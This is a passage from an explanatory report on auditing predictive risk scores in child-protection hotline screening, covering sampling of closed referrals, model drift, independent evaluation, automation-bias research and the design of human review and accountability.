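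Real audits can be much smaller. In Iowa, the federal auditors checked 30 of 19,838 rejected reports, and all 30 met the intake rules. By the same calculation, up to 9.5 percent of the rejected reports, or nearly 1,900, could still have broken the rules. HHS-OIG sensibly published no estimate for the rejected reports. Also, the auditors were testing whether staff had followed the rules, and staff can do so and still close the case of a child in danger.

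In another state, apparently Arkansas, HHS-OIG found nine inappropriately screened-out reports in its sample and recommended that officials review them immediately. Anyone who samples closed cases needs a plan for such findings, because a reviewer who finds a child in danger has to act that day, even if it complicates the statistics.

Reviewers will also miss some cases. If they recognise only 60 percent of the missed cases they see, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with a true rate of about 1.7 percent, or 170 missed cases in 10,000. Planting old referrals with known outcomes in the sample would give a rough measure of how many they catch.

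A home visit would reveal more than a case file, but visiting families at random is hard to defend when the allegation gave the agency no legal ground to investigate. A reasonable compromise is to visit only when the file review finds a concern that meets the legal standard for an investigation. The audit will then detect poor decisions more reliably than harm that is missing from the files.

Auditors can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling high-scoring closed referrals more heavily, as long as they weight the results by group size. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 closed referrals had high scores, and reviewers read 150 from that group and 150 from the other 8,000. They find six missed cases among the high scores (4 percent) and one among the rest (0.67 percent). The weighted estimate is 2,000 × 0.04 + 8,000 × 0.0067, or about 133 missed cases. Applying the unweighted rate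 of seven in 300 to all 10,000 referrals would give about 233. Auditors also need to sample enough low-scoring referrals, especially in Allegheny, where the low-risk notice now sets the decision to "screen out" if every child is at least 7.

Auditors can use later records to check a review of closed cases. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports that 53 percent of the children whom staff screened out between 2010 and 2014 were referred again within two years, and 5 percent entered foster care. In some of these cases, the danger will have begun after the first call. Still, if reviewers at an agency with similar figures find nothing wrong in 300 closed cases, the auditor should suspect the review.

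Hospital and death records can reveal harm that nobody reported to the agency, but they arrive late and miss much neglect. Veale reports that about 65 percent of the children who died in Allegheny County had never been referred before the fatal incident. Linking death records to closed referrals can therefore cover at most about a third of child deaths, and no screening tool could have flagged the others.

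Neither method shows whether the score itself prevents missed cases. To test that, the agency has to withhold scores at random, preferably by household. Suppose 5 percent of children come to serious harm without the score and 4 percent with it. If the agency withholds scores for a tenth of children, it needs about 4,100 children without scores and 36,600 with them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Allegheny's 2018 rate of about 1,900 children a month on GPS referrals, that would take almost two years, and longer once the analysis allows for siblings and repeat referrals.

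Withholding a score is easier to defend than withholding help, because families without a score would still get an ordinary screening decision. In the programme that Veale reviewed, by contrast, the county planned to leave 110 high-risk babies a year without an offer of extra services so that it could measure the effect. But if there is strong evidence that the score prevents harm, the agency should stop withholding it.

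### Drift and contaminated records

An unchanged model can perform worse over time because of drift, which means that new cases come to differ from those in the training data. The inputs may change, as Allegheny's behavioural-health records did, or the same inputs may come to predict a different level of risk, for instance because courts remove fewer children. ACS retrained its model partly because changes in policy and practice had caused drift. ACS had also begun sending more families to a track called CARES instead of a standard investigation, and the model did not score those families until the latest update.

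An agency can check some signs of drift every month. If each score originally covered 5 percent of children and a score of 20 now covers 8 percent, either the families or the data have changed. Checking predictions against outcomes takes longer, because the agency must wait two years to see whether a two-year prediction was right. Veale also advises asking front-line workers what has changed, since they may notice a new drug or a new court practice before it affects the statistics.

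Retraining on recent cases can also reinforce the old model's errors, because its scores influenced which children staff investigated. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children are in equal danger, and 10 percent of investigations in either group lead to removal. The old model scores group A higher, so staff investigate 700 children in A and 300 in B. The records then show 70 removals in A and 30 in B. A new model trained on all 2,000 children would rate A as more than twice as dangerous, and staff using its scores would investigate even more children in A.

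Training only on investigated children would fix the problem in this example, since the removal rate among them is 10 percent in both groups, but the selective-labels problem would remain. Contamination can also make a new model underestimate risk. If high scores bring families help that keeps their children safely at home, the new model may associate the warning signs with low risk.

ACS's new training data run to 2022, more than four years after the tool came into use, so the tool may have affected some of the outcomes they record. The extra reviews covered a small share of investigations, but these were the ones the old model had ranked highest, where a distortion would matter most. An agency can limit the distortion by recording which score staff saw, which model version produced it and what staff did next. Testing each new version on cases where scores were randomly withheld is better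 still, because the score did not influence those decisions.

### Who should do the checking?

Allegheny County hired its evaluators separately from its developers. It chose a research consortium to develop a tool in 2014, then held another competition at the end of 2015 for the evaluations. Stanford University won the contract to study the tool's effects, and Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied how the county introduced it. The ethical review was less independent because Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who wrote it, belonged to the development consortium. The county published their review and its own response alongside the technical reports, so readers can judge the arguments.

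Developers have to document their own work, and nobody knows the model better, but their report cannot serve as the independent audit. In Los Angeles County, the project's principal investigators, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), take full responsibility for *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* and the accuracy of its data. They list the ethical reviewers among the project's contributors.

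An evaluation paid for by the agency can still be useful. The Stanford researchers' account of Allegheny's investigation rate, for example, was less favorable to the county than the county's own headline. Who controls the evaluation matters more than who pays for it. Evaluators should choose the outcomes before seeing the data, get the records without going through the developer, and have the right to publish without the agency's approval. If another public body paid the fee, evaluators would also not have to worry about winning the agency's next contract.

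Government audit offices have more independence but may lack the skills or the mandate to test a model. A 2023 audit by New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined four New York City agencies. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that none had formal policies for tracking the purpose or results of their AI tools. The Administration for Children's Services (ACS) did best. It was the only one with detailed records of its AI tools, and it showed evidence of steps against bias, but good records do not show that a model ranks children correctly.

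In an August 2026 follow-up, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only partly carried out its recommendations. Risk assessments were still voluntary or advisory, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its procedures for checking data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to evaluate tools and take complaints, was due by June, but the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts. In a 2025 audit, DiNapoli's office also called the state government's central oversight of AI "inadequate", Government Technology reported.

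A private supplier can make an audit impossible by treating its model as a trade secret. Before buying, an agency should secure a contract that gives auditors the weights, the data-preparation code, the logs and a working copy to test. If the supplier refuses, the agency cannot carry out half the steps in the table and should not buy the tool. Building a model in-house does not guarantee openness, though. ACS uses no vendor, yet its technical audit became public only because journalists asked for it, and the agency does not tell families, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case.

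Veale recommends publishing the model itself if that would not leak personal data. Otherwise, the agency would describe the model's main inputs, what it predicts, its accuracy for different groups and how the agency maintains it. Researchers and journalists could examine more sensitive material on secure terminals. New York's 2026 disclosure gives the ACS model's purpose, training years and sample sizes, but no accuracy figures. Agencies should publish accuracy figures, a log of faults and the number of missed cases that reviewers found among closed referrals. If reviewers found none, the agency should publish the sample size and the highest rate of missed cases it cannot rule out.

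## What must human review include to catch the model's errors?

Human review can catch a model's errors if reviewers have relevant information that the model doesn't use, and the time and authority to act on it. In child-protection screening, that information is mostly what the caller has just reported. Reviewers therefore have to avoid letting the score distract them from the allegation, especially when the score is low. Experiments support some ways of doing this, but others are supported only by reasoning.

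### Can people do the job that the rules give them?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt.

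Agencies often buy a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one unaided, and cites experiments in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. If an agency distrusts a model and so expects to override it often, Green recommends improving the model or no longer using it.

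The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a related problem in 2016, when it let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and those decisions need a better safeguard than an assurance that the score made no difference.

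The argument is weaker for screening than for pure prediction, because screeners have to notice when the call contains something that changes the assessment, not predict better than the model from the same records. Allegheny's screeners made up for many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score could pick out high-scoring children who later came to little harm.

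### Experiments on people who review advice

The largest relevant experiment tested hiring and lending, not public services. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, they asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men.

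The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed the model's advice as readily as the other group followed the fair model's. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

However, participants had reasons to follow the generic model. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well, the generic model was the more accurate of the two, and they had no information about the applicants that the generic model lacked. The experiment is good evidence that a warning won't make reviewers correct a bias, but weaker evidence about how a screener would act after just hearing a child's account that isn't in the model's data.

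EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends continuous monitoring of the results and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Participants had asked for such guidance. In interviews, they also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

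Research on courts is closer to child protection. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of judges and algorithms, reports that judges given one pretrial risk assessment followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, though they may have made many of those decisions without it. The review also describes research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using additional information. That fits the screening evidence and suggests that Green's conclusion is too broad, but an agency still has to find out whether its own staff override risk scores well.

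### Which safeguards have been tested?

The table covers the studies discussed here.

| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Staff record a first judgement before they see the score | Tested in other fields, with mixed results |
| A high score sets a default | Before-and-after comparisons in Allegheny, and a calculation from the Colorado trial |
| A low score never closes a case | Reasoned |
| Staff write down why they override | Reasoned, with some reports of a drawback |
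| A second person reads disputed cases | Reasoned |
| Staff have protected time | Reasoned, with indirect support |
| Staff learn what the model leaves out | General training tested elsewhere, with limited effect; practice on wrong scores only reasoned |
| Investigators don't see the score | Reasoned; a trial with supervisors suggests a possible cost |

### A first judgement

People who commit to an answer before they see advice may be less likely to accept the advice automatically. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that in one-off tasks such measures reduced over-reliance more consistently than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three measures of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking.

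A first judgement can also be hard to give up. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can make people more attached to a mistaken first judgement. In Douglas County, where teams generally decided before opening the score, Eiermann and colleagues found that the score changed only two of 207 decisions.

As a compromise, the screener could write down what the caller alleges, whether it meets the legal standard for an investigation and whether the child is in immediate danger before opening the score. The screener would decide whether to screen the case in or out only after seeing the score. This should keep the score from influencing how the allegation is recorded, without committing the screener to a decision beforehand, but an agency would need to test it.

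### Defaults for high and low scores

Haim and Vaithianathan think a risk score may make no difference if staff are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants the score to matter may have to back it with a rule. They propose a default screen-in, and think team discussion makes staff less likely to follow it blindly. Grimon and Mills doubt that such a rule would help once teams can see the score.

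Both could be right, because the western county's teams used the score less than the Colorado trial's teams seem to have. An agency could start by showing the score without a default, and add one later if children in the high-scoring cases that staff close often come to harm.

Defaults that close low-scoring cases are more dangerous than defaults that send high-scoring cases to investigation. Under the rules that Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes, the software defaults to "screen out" when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. But if the software wrongly defaults to an investigation, a caseworker visits and may discover the mistake, whereas probably nobody visits if it wrongly defaults to closing the case.

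A low score should therefore never close a case alone or set the default decision. Staff could still cite it as one reason among others, since families also need protection from pointless investigations. For a different Allegheny model, which selects families for voluntary help, Veale recommended at least one route into the service that relies mainly on professional judgement. Families who have just moved to the county, for example, may have no local records. The same reasoning applies to screening, where missing records can be mistaken for evidence that a home is safe.

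### Reasons, second readers and time

Written reasons for overrides let an auditor check later whether they were sensible, but having to write them can discourage people from overriding. Some Allegheny screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a civil-society worker suggested that caseworkers might be too short of time to disagree with Avola, a decision-support tool, particularly if they had to justify the disagreement in a report that quality-assurance staff would check.

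The simplest remedy is to ask staff for a reason whether they agree with the score or reject it, so that both take the same amount of writing. One sentence about the allegation would usually be enough. Allegheny makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so at a minute each, the sentences would take the whole office about an hour and a half a day.

A second reader could help because social workers differ in how they judge the same kind of case. *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making* (2025) considers some variation inevitable when workers turn many uncertain facts into one definite decision. Suppose each reader wrongly closes 20 percent of serious cases. If two readers made independent mistakes, and either could order a visit, they would miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). However, two people reading the same thin file will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would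 probably be higher.

A second reader also adds needless visits. If each reader would investigate 30 percent of the families where nothing serious is wrong, two independent readers would together investigate 51 percent (1 − 0.7²). It makes sense to limit second readings to a few kinds of case, such as high-scoring referrals that staff want to close. Allegheny has about 90 of these a month, as estimated earlier, and second readings of 15 minutes each would take about 23 hours a month.

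Reviewing only the cases where staff disagree with the score misses those where both are wrong. A second person should therefore review any proposal to close an allegation of sexual abuse or serious injury, whatever the score. Also reviewing a few randomly chosen closures would help reveal other kinds of mistakes.

Both readers need time to do much. The apparent benefit in the Colorado trial was in the longer discussions, but those were probably about the complicated referrals, so the extra time may not have caused it. Managers could still set a minimum time for cases where the score and the allegation suggest different levels of risk.

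*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. "High because of family history" does not meet that condition, because the screener has to read the whole file to check it. A link to the three reports that raised the score most might meet it.

### What staff and investigators should know

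Screeners need to know what the model leaves out, but for a long time Allegheny's screeners didn't. According to the county's 2024 review, they didn't know which data the AFST used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. The Colorado workers knew what their tool included and had helped to design it. That may have contributed to the better results there, but the trial didn't test whether it did.

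Telling people to be careful isn't enough. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. For screeners, these could include a serious first allegation about a family with no records, a score raised by another person's jail term, and a score lowered by a failed database query. The exercises should also include correct scores that staff will be tempted to reject, or staff may just learn to distrust the tool.

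Hiding the score from investigators, as Allegheny does, keeps the investigation a separate check on the model. An investigator who knew the score might look harder for trouble in a family with a high score, such as 19, or doubt what a child says in a family with a low one, such as 2. Removals influenced by the score would also contaminate the next model's training data.

A hidden score can't direct help later in the case, as it seems to have done in Northampton, where Baron and colleagues studied supervisors who could see it. An agency could try to keep the investigator's findings independent of the score and still use it to direct help, by showing it to the supervisor only after the investigator has recorded those findings. Even then, investigators can sometimes guess that a score was high, for instance if a trivial allegation has led to a full investigation.

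### A first report of sexual abuse with a score of 2

Suppose a school counsellor calls about a nine-year-old girl who says that her mother's boyfriend has been touching her at night. The family has never come to the agency's attention, and the boyfriend moved in three months ago. The model uses only past records and gives the case a score of 2.

Before opening the tool, the screener writes that the child has made a specific allegation of sexual abuse against an adult in her home and will return there this afternoon. The score plays no part in the decision, because Colorado requires an investigation of a clear allegation like this, and in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, state rules send sexual-abuse allegations to the formal track.

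The arithmetic points the same way. Suppose the family's records alone suggest a 1 in 200 chance of serious abuse, or odds of 1 to 199. Suppose also that a specific allegation like this is 50 times as common when abuse is happening as when it isn't. Then:

odds after the call = odds before the call × 50 = 50/199

That is a probability of about 20 percent (50 out of 249), forty times the original estimate. The numbers are invented, but they show that a clean record offers little reassurance once a child has described abuse.

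The score could still do harm if staff used it to decide how soon to visit. A team that can choose between a three-day and a five-day response might pick the slower one because of a low score, such as 2. The ban on closing a case because of a low score should therefore also cover delaying a visit for that reason.

The investigator goes out without knowing the score. If the mother believes her daughter and makes the boyfriend leave, the girl may never enter foster care. The model's prediction that removal was unlikely would then be correct, even though the girl had been abused. Agencies should use cases like this in training, because reading a score of 2 as "safe" is a mistake however well the model predicts removal.

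A call in which the counsellor reports only worrying behaviour and names no adult is a harder test. The legal rule might not apply, and the team might want to close the case. The low score would also support closing it, so a rule that sends cases to a second reader only when the team and the score disagree would not send this one. The rule based on the type of allegation would still have someone read the case again.

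### Who should answer for a wrong decision?

Whoever had the power to prevent a mistake should be responsible for it. That includes a screener who ignores the counsellor's account and a supervisor who approves closing the case without reading that account. Agency managers are responsible for the cut-offs, the defaults and the number of cases each person has to decide in an hour. If the software shows a wrong number because of faulty code, the vendor should answer to the agency, and the agency to the family.

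People tend to blame a system's errors on the person closest to the decision. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed how the police had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief's department had adopted a system with a known high error rate.

The same could happen in child protection. FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* stresses that trained professionals remain responsible for all decisions, but also that the agency should remain accountable for outcomes. After a bad decision, an agency could quote the first point and forget its own accountability.

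According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), European law seems to make the person overseeing a high-risk system responsible for checking it against the accuracy that its supplier expects. That person must also protect people's fundamental rights, and the supplier's fairness statistics don't settle whether a decision was discriminatory. A screener can hardly do all this alone during a 15-minute discussion, so the agency has to do much of it through audits.

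Green would put more of the burden on managers. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval. Applied strictly, these requirements might rule out the trials that produce such evidence. A limited pilot with random assignment and a fixed end date would be a reasonable exception.

### What a child's death can do to overrides

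Agencies face more public anger over a missed case than over a needless investigation, and *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making* describes how this imbalance sustains a bias towards intervening. For example, CBS News' *Philadelphia City Council looks to dismantle privatized child welfare system*, from November 2026, reports that the council questioned the head of the city's human-services department after a child's death. That dispute was about private contractors, but a risk score could greatly increase the pressure on individual workers.

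Suppose supervisors close 1,000 high-scoring referrals in a year, and one of the children later dies. The inquiry finds that a supervisor signed the decision to close the case despite a score of 19. It doesn't examine the other 999 closures, most of which may have been sensible. Other supervisors learn that overriding a high score can end a career, while a needless visit rarely has consequences for them. They stop overriding, and the default becomes an automatic decision even though the rules haven't changed.

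A low score could have the opposite effect by giving staff an excuse to close a case that worries them. Neither reaction is inevitable, since research reported by the Associated Press found that Allegheny's staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time in the tool's first years.

An inquiry could reduce the pressure by comparing the fatal decision with others that looked similar at the time, and by asking what the supervisor knew then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overriding a score not harm a worker's career under targets for the number of cases handled. Managers would still discipline carelessness, including following a score without reading the allegation.

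### How could a family challenge a score?

A family first has to learn that a score exists, and the investigator may not know it, so a parent or their lawyer would do better to ask the agency in writing. They can ask whether it scored the referral, what staff saw, and which model version and records were used to produce the score. The agency may refuse to answer, depending on the rights that apply there.

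The records are usually the best place to look for a mistake. Suppose they include a jail term served by another man with the father's name. Without it, the score would have been 13 instead of 18, and the default screen-in would not have applied. The agency should correct the record, recalculate the score and review the screening decision. If the investigator has found real danger in the meantime, the correction doesn't invalidate that evidence, and the parent would have to contest it separately.

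Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to challenge the decision, and many of them lack the knowledge or the means to complain. An agency could make complaining easier by telling families about the score when the investigation ends and naming someone outside the screening team who can review it.

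None of this helps a child if staff have wrongly closed the case. The family may not know about the referral, and telling them could expose the caller or alert an abuser. The person who made the report is often best placed to object. Where the law allows, the agency can tell a teacher or counsellor who made a report that it has closed the case, so that they can ask a supervisor to read it again or call back with what the child has said since.
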